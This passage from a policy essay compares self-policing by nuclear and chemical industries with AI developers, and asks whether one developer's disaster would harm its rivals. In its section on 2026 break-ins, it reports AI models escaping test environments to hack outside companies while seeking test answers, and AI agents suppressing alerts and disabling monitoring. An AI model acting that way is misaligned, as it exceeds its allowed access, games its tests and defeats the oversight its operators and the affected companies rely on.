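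The NRC is planning to inspect power plants less, and Nieh has defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the plan goes ahead, researchers may get their first chance to see how INPO performs with a less active regulator. The change would be risky, since utilities may take INPO seriously partly because they fear the NRC.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical executives soon described their position much as the utilities had. Barnett and King quote Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, who recalled realising that even a perfect safety record would not protect Dow from the effects of a competitor's accident. Opinion polls suggest he was right to worry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable view of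 the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from the rest of the industry.

The companies' trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme it made a condition of membership at the end of the 1980s. Jennifer Nash compared environmental codes across American trade associations and found that the codes had emerged only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. This supports the idea that a bad shared reputation leads companies to organise.

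However, the chemical companies did not copy INPO. Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

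Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers can compare members with non-members. King and Lenox did this for about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

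The companies that joined were mostly those with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. They also tended to pollute more than similar companies, as one would expect if some joined to look respectable.

Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That method can detect an effect only at companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, but the pace of improvement rose after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest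 that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Responsible Care looks better when judged by accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001 and found that joining reduced accidents at members' plants. To account for the possibility that safer companies were more likely to join, they used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but should not have affected their accidents directly.

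A scheme without inspectors could therefore do some good, at least where companies already had their own reasons to improve. A company that has an accident pays for much of it. Barnett and King found that a typical chemical accident, injuring three or four employees, cost the company about 1.4 percent of its share value, and that a death cost it another 2.6 percent. Ordinary emissions are much less likely to cost a company anything, so free advice and meetings with other companies gave polluters little reason to reduce them.

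### How the spillover losses disappeared

Barnett and King also measured how chemical accidents affected the share prices of other companies in the industry. They tracked those prices for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost a company with operations in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of its value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, and afterwards it was negligible.

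The spillover loss grew, the companies organised, and the loss shrank, which is the order we would expect if shared fate led to self-policing. But the estimate for the years before Bhopal is based on only about 4 percent of the observations, which probably means about four accidents. Barnett and King take no position on whether losses of this size moved the companies to act, and they think fear of a much bigger accident also mattered.

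The decline could also have happened because investors forgot about Bhopal. Barnett and King tested this by adding the time since the disaster to their analysis, and found it made no significant difference. Fading memories also would not explain why the spillover loss was smaller when the company that had the accident belonged to Responsible Care.

Members received no more protection than non-members from accidents at other companies. The protection depended on whether the company at fault was a member, so each member was paying to protect its competitors from its own accidents. Barnett and King think membership provided this protection mainly by improving communication. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, told local officials what chemicals they handled, and helped one another respond when something went wrong. The trade association also spent millions on advertising. After visiting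 an Exxon chemical plant, one city manager said he had lost many of his fears, even though he still expected accidents.

Barnett and King did not measure this communication directly, but their explanation fits the evidence on pollution. It also suggests that a shared reputation can lead companies to reassure the public without becoming much safer. If the reassurance works, companies no longer lose money from one another's accidents, so they have less reason to pay for inspections and other self-policing.

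### What outside certification changed

Critics had complained about the lack of checks from the beginning. In 1996 the trade association arranged for people from other chemical companies to review members' management systems, but these reviewers did not look for violations. Two years later, campaigners asked members' plants for information that Responsible Care required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it.

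By 2002 government rules had caught up with many of the programme's requirements, and some companies were trying to distance themselves from it. The association then decided to require every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to comply. According to a federal report that Andrew King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in reforming the programme.

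*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) tested whether certification reduced accidents. It compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants before and after 2005, using data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. Certification had no significant effect on accidents overall, on fatal accidents or on accidents that involved breaches of safety codes. The data end only three years after the first round of certificates, and serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

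Li and colleagues cite a related study in which members did reduce their pollution by more than non-members once certification began. They think certification helped with pollution because the programme had been failing there, and added little on safety because the programme had already done what it could. They also found no sign that members had fewer accidents than non-members over the period from 1995 to 2010. Either the early benefit had worn off or the rest of the industry had caught up.

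By the earlier arithmetic, chemical companies already gained enough from preventing most accidents to pay for the precautions. But pollution did little harm to the company that caused it, and members improved only after outsiders began to check. A reactor operator's situation resembles both. A meltdown would ruin the operator, but the chance of one in any given year is so small that skipping a precaution may seem harmless.

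### Reactors in competitive markets

If utilities cooperated partly because they did not compete, the opening of electricity markets should have put their cooperation at risk. As governments ended price regulation in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. The new owners had to sell at the wholesale market price and could not count on a state commission to let them recover their costs. Some policymakers feared they would spend less on safety.

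*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with the half that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors, which had fewer fires, fewer sudden changes in power that indicate a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Their workers also received less radiation. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they all indicate improvement. Electricity output at these reactors also rose by about 10 percentage points.

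Hausman attributes this to the profit a reactor makes while running. Once built, a nuclear plant is cheap to operate, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $30 a megawatt-hour takes in $720,000 a day. An independent owner loses that income during a shutdown, while a regulated utility might recover some of the cost from its customers. The new owners therefore had good reason to maintain their equipment. Hausman adds that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that an owner about to close a plant permanently might skip repairs.

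The result shows that American reactors could remain safe without a monopoly or regulated prices. It is weaker evidence on whether companies will police one another under competition, because INPO and the NRC covered both groups of reactors. Companies may also still have gained little from a competitor's shutdown. When one reactor stops, the wholesale price may rise a little for the other generators in that market, but none of them wins a loyal customer, and a serious accident could still bring expensive new rules for all of them.

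Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, point out that most nuclear companies had owned only one or two reactors, and that the sales also brought many reactors under fewer owners. When a company owns many reactors, an accident at one causes it losses at the others too. In the earlier example of 50 plants, an owner with a single plant refuses a $25 million safety measure because it is worth only $20 million to that owner. A company with 14 plants would lose $2 billion at the plant that had the accident and $40 million at each of the other 13. The same measure would be worth $25.2 million to that company, so it would pay for the measure without outside pressure. Consolidation could therefore have improved safety even if competition on its own did some harm.

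### The reactor start-ups of 2026

In April 2026 Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors that belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Place warned of "the risk to the entire industry" if the nuclear companies did not all come together. Lee and McCarthy had made much the same argument to the utilities, but the new companies found it less persuasive.

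Oklo said it hoped to join the supplier programme within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join an INPO programme but would not commit. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said INPO's approach would need careful adaptation to smaller reactors, and that it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee them. In the meantime, he said, Aalo would use INPO's best practices, so it expected to benefit from some of the institute's work without joining. Morris, now an industry consultant, thinks new companies question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profit. They have not seen INPO make plants more reliable and tend to regard it as more red tape.

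Operators of small reactors could reasonably object to INPO membership because of their size. In 2010 INPO cost its members about $950,000 per reactor. A 10-megawatt reactor running all year and selling its power at $100 a megawatt-hour would earn less than $9 million, so that fee would take more than a tenth of its revenue. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling at the same price, it would take about a thousandth. INPO would presumably charge a small reactor less, but a full inspection would also be hard to justify for a reactor with only a few staff.

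The companies went ahead quickly. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on 6 July that four new reactors had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, by President Trump's 4 July deadline. Three belonged to Antares, Valar and Aalo, all from the group of nine, and the fourth to Deployable Energy, which was in a related programme. Aalo had broken ground only eight months earlier, but its test ran at zero power, so it did not show how the reactor would behave when producing useful heat. By early November, five reactor designs had reached criticality since June, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

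INPO also made some progress. On 21 July the reactor company TerraPower, which was already in the supplier programme, announced that INPO had accepted it as an operating member. TerraPower was not one of the nine pilot companies, and Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) described it as the first of the new companies to join, so none of the nine had become a full member by then. TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt commercial plant in Wyoming under an NRC construction permit and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028.

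The pilot companies have not yet needed an NRC licence. The Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone to ramp up nuclear* explains that the Department of Energy can authorise test reactors but cannot license commercial ones. Several of the companies expected to start applying to the NRC later in 2026. They will also need insurers, who take INPO's standards into account. If these pressures matter more than a sense of shared fate, the companies should begin joining INPO as they approach commercial operation, whether or not anyone has an accident.

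Most of the start-ups had no reactor for INPO to evaluate in April, so their slow response doesn't show that they don't care about safety. The supplier programme already included 10 companies from outside the pilot, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more and was in early talks with another five. The slow response is still a problem for the simplest version of Rees's theory. Companies with unfinished reactors lost the most after Three Mile Island, so start-ups that depend on investors and future licences should be especially afraid of one another's accidents. They may believe that the public would see their small reactors as different, though after Chernobyl Italians closed plants of a different type from the one that failed. Or they may understand the danger and prefer to let the established utilities pay for preventing accidents.

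INPO itself does not rely on the fear of a shared loss to recruit newcomers. Its web page for them, *New Nuclear*, offers help with starting up new plants, loans of experienced staff and support after an incident. Place also argues that working together lowers costs. A company would want these benefits even if no other company's accident could hurt it.

### Which conditions the cases support

The four cases met the earlier model's five conditions for self-policing to very different degrees.

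| Condition | Utilities after 1979 | Chemical companies before 2005 | Reactors in competitive markets | Reactor start-ups in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large spillovers | Yes | Yes after Bhopal, then negligible | Probably | Probably |
| Small diversion gains | Yes | Smaller than the losses | Probably | Uncertain |
| Few, similar companies | Yes | No | Yes, and fewer owners than before | No |
| Conduct visible to competitors | Yes, through INPO | Barely | Yes, through INPO | Not yet |
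| Means of pressure | Yes, with help from the NRC | Very little | Yes, with help from the NRC | Little until they need licences and insurance |
| Result | Thorough inspections and fewer unplanned outages | Better public relations, fewer accidents at first, no faster cuts in pollution | Safety at least as good as at regulated reactors | Few had joined an INPO programme by July |

The chemical companies are the best evidence that large spillovers are not enough to produce effective self-policing. They recognised the danger and set up a joint scheme, but without inspectors or penalties it improved their reputation more than it reduced their emissions. The improvement in pollution after 2005 supports the conditions on visibility and pressure, because certification added an outside check while the industry stayed large and varied.

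The evidence for small diversion gains is weaker. Reactors did well in competitive markets, but nobody has observed nuclear operators competing hard for the same customers. The effect of the number of companies is also hard to isolate. King and Lenox suggest that INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care struggled because it had fewer companies, less competition and a regulator that could punish offenders. With only two industries to compare, any of the three could have been decisive.

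The start-ups' hesitation supports the conditions on similarity and pressure. Their reactors differ from one another and from the ones INPO knows, and the established utilities cannot make them join. The number of start-ups to persuade will also grow. In August, POWER Magazine reported that the pilot's successor programme had added 13 projects from 12 companies, though some of these make fuel or isotopes rather than run reactors.

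Rees's claim that shared fate led the utilities to organise therefore has some support from outside nuclear power, since the chemical companies also organised after a disaster. There is much less support for the claim that shared fate also produces effective policing, because in the cases where operators accepted close inspection, a government agency could also shut them down.

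## Would one AI developer's disaster fall on the others?

Cristian Trout thinks AI developers are in much the same position as the utilities. He argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, written in December 2025, that the catastrophes experts fear from AI are largely a collective risk, because a disaster at one developer would make the public lose trust in the whole industry. No such accident had happened when he wrote, so he argued mainly from nuclear power. In 2026 several developers' AI systems broke into other companies' computers, and the aftermath gives a first, limited indication of how losses spread.

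Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI products, and his paper recommends a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. The company did not fund the research, but an insurer stands to gain if readers conclude that developers neglect a danger they all share.

### Why Trout expects a shared loss

Trout begins with ordinary errors, which customers can see for themselves. People who use a chatbot every day can judge how reliable it is, and they can look up published tests of how often it makes things up, so a developer's reputation for such errors depends mostly on its own products. Business customers find it harder to judge the risks of a system they use widely, but some AI companies now promise to cover certain legal costs, and insurers have begun to sell policies for smaller accidents.

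None of this helps much with catastrophes, because nobody can compare developers' records on an event that has never happened. Trout expects a first disaster to get enormous media coverage when the public is already pessimistic about AI. He thinks that in the worst case the industry could shrink or collapse in a new "AI winter", like earlier periods when funding for the field dried up. Consumers might then lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

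He expects free-riding, since a careless developer would leave most of the cost to its competitors. He also thinks good intentions would not be enough, because of what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to take it. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent. With n developers, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

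1 − 0.98ⁿ

The risk is about 10 percent with five developers and 33 percent with 20. If developers rely on similar tests, their mistakes will tend to coincide, so each additional developer will add less risk.

The argument's weak point is its comparison with nuclear power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is harder to detect than nuclear material, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That defence works for policy ideas in general, but Trout's prediction holds only if the public, officials and investors would treat AI developers as they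 treated nuclear utilities.

Trout mentions aviation as another possible comparison but does not pursue it. Aviation may be closer to AI than nuclear power is in one respect, because airline passengers, like chatbot users, can switch to a competitor.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its AI had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI was apparently looking for answers to a cybersecurity test it was taking. Fortune (2026) reported that it had also got into four other accounts by using exposed passwords and a security gap left by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The first losses therefore fell on companies that had no part in training the model.

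Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

The main consequences that followed, and the companies they fell on, were these.

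| Date in 2026 | Consequence | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|
| September | Stock market listing postponed to 2027 | OpenAI |
| 29 September | White House accord on safety controls | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| 12 November | Nonprofits' lawsuit to halt new models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | OpenAI |

These events are an imperfect test of shared fate. After Three Mile Island, economists could study dozens of utilities that had no accident. But by the end of September 2026, four of the leading American developers had disclosed break-ins, so anything they suffered afterwards may have been a response to their own conduct. What happened to SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and to the chipmaker Nvidia is better evidence of a spillover, because neither company was among the four.

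### Two lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the July attack. He has since sued, alleging that the company is a "public nuisance" and asking a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

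The two sides were also arguing, in effect, about whether the blame should spread to other developers. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. If he is right, a developer with better security deserves little of the blame. If OpenAI is right that the problem comes from the technology, people should worry about every developer that uses it. A company in trouble has good reason to blame the technology. General Public Utilities had similarly defended its undamaged reactor by pointing out how closely other plants resembled it.

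It is not clear why California sued only OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack was the first of these incidents to become public and received the most attention. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users. OpenAI's openness may also have made it easier to sue than a developer that publishes less. Bonta's complaint cites the company's own report, from October, that AI agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

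A case against one company can still hurt the rest later. If a court decides that developing advanced models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, California could use the ruling against OpenAI's competitors. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack one of "80 known incidents", so he would have other incidents to cite.

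Four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Like the nuclear moratorium Congress considered in 1979, such an order would apply to developers regardless of how careful they had been.

SpaceX's presence among the defendants suggests that some blame spread beyond OpenAI. But the nonprofits also cited the companies' own admissions that AI could someday destroy humanity, and they were worried about more than the break-ins. The full title of their announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), lists bioweapons before cyberattacks. The nonprofits might have sued even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment, though their case would have been weaker.

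### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is the clearest sign that AI developers share the regulatory consequences of safety failures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page document as Washington's response to an alarming run of such failures. President Trump called it "morally binding". It covers independent audits and protection against AI getting into systems by accident (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

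In early December the six signatories agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then each company also aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, has the same deadlines as OpenAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

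The cost so far is small. Suppose the accord requires a developer to employ 100 extra people at $500,000 each and pay an auditor $20 million. That would cost $70 million a year, or about 0.14 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue of around $50 billion. After Three Mile Island, the Atomic Industrial Forum expected a draft list of changes to cost at least $28 million per reactor, and hundreds of millions for some.

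The government did not stop anyone from releasing models, whereas the NRC had stopped issuing licences. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for the quick release of the model involved, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant designed to act more independently. Trump also used the occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres, which the signatories wanted.

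The response was mild partly because no American agency licenses AI models. The NRC could send instructions to reactor owners within four days because they already needed its permission to operate. For AI, officials would have to find authority in an existing law, or Congress would have to pass a new one, which it had not done by mid-November. Losses from regulation may therefore come more slowly after an AI accident than they did for utilities, but they would not necessarily be smaller.

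Congress may now regulate AI. Democrats, who have stressed the need to do so, won both houses in the November elections. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The break-ins can explain only part of this change. The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters with those complaints could have wanted stricter rules even if no AI had hacked anyone.

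### Investors

An event study of the July attack would provide little evidence about the companies most involved, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were publicly traded, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even a large loss in AI might barely affect their share prices.

Share prices on Monday 14 September gave a better indication of investors' fears. Over the weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that developers should slow down to deal with safety risks, and Altman had agreed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Nvidia fell by more than 3 percent while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. If investors had expected a slowdown to hurt every developer, shares in all of them should have fallen.

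The S&P 500 index fell only 0.48 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the index, a fall of about 1 percent would have been normal, so the abnormal return was around −2 percent or somewhat worse. The slowdown may not explain all of that, because oil prices and long-term interest rates also rose that day, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates on the Wednesday.

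The other shares may have risen because companies such as Meta were spending vast sums on data centres and could spend less in a slower race. A general slowdown would therefore hurt the company that sells the chips but might help its customers, at least for a while. Utilities with half-built reactors in 1979 could not save in this way because they had already spent the money.

This comfort would not last if an accident forced developers to stop after they had built or leased their data centres. The Next Web reported that by late October five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, much of it for AI. If a ban on new models idled $100 billion of equipment bought with money borrowed at 8 percent, the interest alone would be about $22 million a day. Developers could still sell their existing models, though, so the ban would not idle all their equipment.

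Investors have shown little sign of treating a loss at one of the two best-known developers as a loss for both. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while Anthropic went ahead. On 19 November, three days after California sued OpenAI, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The shares rose 17 percent that day, later fell below the offer price, and then recovered. The break-ins may have reduced the amount Anthropic raised, but they evidently did not frighten investors away from the industry.

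They did not clearly frighten investors away from OpenAI either. Basu writes that in late September the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Commercial problems that began before the attack could also have been a reason to delay the listing. *OpenAI-Linked Stocks Slump on Report of Startup Missing Targets* describes missed monthly sales targets and gains by competitors earlier in the year. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 11 percent on that news, and several suppliers of computing power or chips lost about 3 percent before the American market opened. An accident at OpenAI could likewise hurt its backers and suppliers more than its competitors.

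### Customers who can switch

A company can replace ChatGPT with Claude or Google's Gemini much more easily than a household in Pennsylvania could replace Metropolitan Edison, so the diversion gain (G in the earlier arithmetic) could be large. Suppose an accident costs OpenAI a tenth of its $50 billion in annual revenue, and four competitors split 80 percent of the lost business equally. Each gains $1 billion a year in sales. Its profit from those sales is smaller, because serving the new customers costs money. Even so, new rules and public distrust would have to cost each competitor hundreds of millions of dollars a year to outweigh the gain.

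It is hard to tell whether anything like this happened in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though the company says it is growing rapidly. A loss of trust after the attack could explain this, but so could competition, which was already taking OpenAI's customers in the spring.

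Strong brands also help to keep the blame on one company. OpenAI described the July attack as the work of AI it was testing internally, but Swenson describes it as "OpenAI's ChatGPT" hacking another company. Readers who remember the story that way will associate it with a product they can stop using. The New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins. Such details give the public a reason to distrust one company's managers in particular. The Kemeny Commission's findings might have had the same effect for Metropolitan Edison if they had not been so critical of the whole industry.

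Companies that offer a different kind of product may also gain. On 27 July Nvidia and other technology companies launched an alliance to improve the security of open AI models, which anyone can download. Financial News' *Big Tech Forms an 'Open AI Security Alliance'* (2026) adds that when Hugging Face tried to defend itself with leading American companies' models, it ran into their safety guardrails. A failure by a developer that keeps its models closed had thus become an argument for open models.

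### A state that wants AI to succeed

The American government has strong reasons to limit the damage from an accident. Trump considers rapid progress in AI necessary to stay ahead of China, and in September he promised not to "stifle" it. Reliance on AI across the economy would also make a long ban costly. Italy could give up its few reactors fairly easily, but banks, hospitals and government offices that relied on AI would resist losing it.

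Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for a company taking less care because it expects the government to bear part of its losses. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion of liability, and a catastrophe could cost far more. The government might lend the company money, give it favourable contracts, or pay for the emergency response and the victims' relief. He notes that the government provided little such help after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

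He also argues that a rescue and a regulatory backlash are to some extent mutually exclusive, so anyone who expects the government to prop up AI developers should worry less that it will punish them all. That is partly right, but governments can do both. After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks received public money and then had to obey much stricter rules. A rescue may even create a spillover loss. Congress could charge Google and Anthropic for damage from a disaster that OpenAI could not pay for, as Japan charged other nuclear utilities after Fukushima.

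### What would make the loss spread

Developers build their models in similar ways. Trout notes that methods for training a model on people's judgments of its answers, and later refinements of them, are central to today's leading systems. The models also seem to share some weaknesses, since models from four companies broke into real systems during tests within a few months. People who heard about one case could reasonably suspect that the same thing might happen at other developers.

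If an accident at one AI developer hurt the others, only part of their loss would be a true spillover, as with utilities' shares after Three Mile Island. If an accident at OpenAI revealed a flaw in Claude too, Anthropic could fix the flaw, but it could do much less if the public still distrusted Claude afterwards.

New laws would also affect other developers, because legislators usually write laws for a category of company. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, applies to developers based on the computing power they use and their revenue, regardless of their safety record. A federal law passed after a disaster would probably work the same way. Investigators might need months to find out what went wrong, and Congress could act before they finished.

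The size of the accident matters most. When the victims are a few technology companies, a court can work out which developer caused the harm and make it pay. If an AI system shut down hospitals or killed hundreds of people, most people would hear about the danger of AI before they heard about one company's security practices. Three Mile Island injured nobody but caused days of public fear. The break-ins of 2026 did not frighten ordinary people like that, so their modest consequences are weak evidence against Trout's prediction about a catastrophe.

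His prediction is most convincing for losses from regulation. There is much less evidence that customers would leave all developers at once. They can switch to another developer, and they increasingly need the product. A severe accident could easily bring the most careful developer more customers while also subjecting it to many more rules.

### China and open models

The White House accord does not bind any Chinese developer, but other governments' responses to an American accident could still affect them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, so a European response could extend to Chinese developers. China's own government might also tighten its rules, at least temporarily, as it did for new reactors after Fukushima.

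Chinese developers would also have more to gain than most from an accident. If the United States responded by restricting its own companies, they could lose foreign customers to Chinese developers, who would not have to follow the same rules. Customers can download many Chinese models and run them themselves. American politicians may hesitate to punish the whole industry partly because they fear losing business to China, and that hesitation makes one American developer's accident less damaging to the others.

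An accident caused by a Chinese model might harm American developers less than one caused by another American company, because they could tell customers and Congress that it showed the need for trustworthy American AI. But Chernobyl hurt American utilities even though it happened in the Soviet Union, and American and Chinese AI models are much more alike than American and Soviet reactors were.

Open-weight models, which users can download and modify, make responsibility harder to establish. Suppose criminals take a model released by one company, remove its safeguards with a method published by another group, and use it to attack a power grid. The developer, the group that published the method and the criminals could all be partly to blame. Legislators might respond to an untraceable AI attack by restricting every open-weight model, as they made all chemical producers pay for toxic waste dumps.

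A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already copied, whereas a company that sells access to its AI can switch it off after an accident, as a utility can shut down a reactor. The danger from an open-weight model may continue for years, and each new misuse would remind the public of it. So whatever country they are in, developers that release models openly probably share a closer fate with one another than with those that keep their models closed.

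### Disasters an industry could not survive

The losses described so far can occur only if someone survives to bear them. The damage at Three Mile Island was confined to one site, so the other utilities survived and could learn from the accident.

Some of the disasters that AI developers themselves describe might leave no courts to assign blame and no industry to reform. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the nonprofits' lawsuit raises the possibility of people permanently losing control of AI. A less extreme accident could also be impossible to undo, for instance if a system kept copying itself to computers around the world.

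A shared financial loss is a poor measure of such dangers, because shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day. If a competitor's disaster would wipe out that value, cutting the chance of the disaster by one percentage point is worth about $17.5 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. The figure is the same whether the disaster ends the AI industry or kills everyone on Earth. Executives and shareholders presumably also care about their own lives, but their companies' accounts do not reflect that.

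The more serious problem is that the utilities began planning joint inspections only after an accident. If AI developers also wait for a disaster to convince them, they will be relying on the first one to be small enough to survive. The break-ins of 2026 were small enough, and unlike the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, they quickly became public. But OpenAI bore most of the consequences, and even it could keep selling its products.

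## Would that risk lead AI developers to police one another?

A disaster at one AI developer could lead to new rules for every developer, but it could also bring some of its rivals new customers. If a rival would gain more from those customers than the rules would cost it, it has no financial reason to help prevent the disaster.

### When a rival's accident pays

Suppose the industry has five developers, about the number of frontier labs that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted. An accident at one of them costs each of the other four $10 billion through new rules and public distrust, but each also makes $12 billion in profit from customers who leave the company at fault, so every rival ends up $2 billion better off. Policing that cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point would therefore cost each rival an average of $20 million in forgone profit, plus the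 cost of inspections.

Policing becomes worthwhile for rivals if the diversion gain is only $2 billion, perhaps because frightened customers stop buying AI from anyone. Each rival then loses $8 billion, and the same policing is worth $80 million to each of them, more than the $50 million the table assumes it costs.

| Diversion gain per rival | Effect of the accident on each rival | Value of policing to one rival | Value to all four | Who would pay for it? |
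|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | Gains $2 billion | −$20 million | −$80 million | Nobody |
| $9 billion | Loses $1 billion | $10 million | $40 million | Nobody |
| $7 billion | Loses $3 billion | $30 million | $120 million | The four together |
| $2 billion | Loses $8 billion | $80 million | $320 million | Any one of them |

With only five developers, one company may have enough at stake to pay for policing by itself, which no company would have done in the earlier example of 50.

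The rivals would probably not gain equally, though. If the company at fault sold mainly to programmers, the developer with the next-best coding product might win most of its customers, while the other three won few. Those three might want inspections that the coding rival had a reason to oppose, and that rival would often be the company best able to judge the product being inspected.

The balance also depends on the size of the accident, since a catastrophe is more likely than a modest failure to bring rules that hurt everyone. Developers therefore have more reason to police one another against disasters that have never happened than to look into each other's small failures. But inspectors would learn how to prevent disasters by studying small failures, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

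### The race for market share

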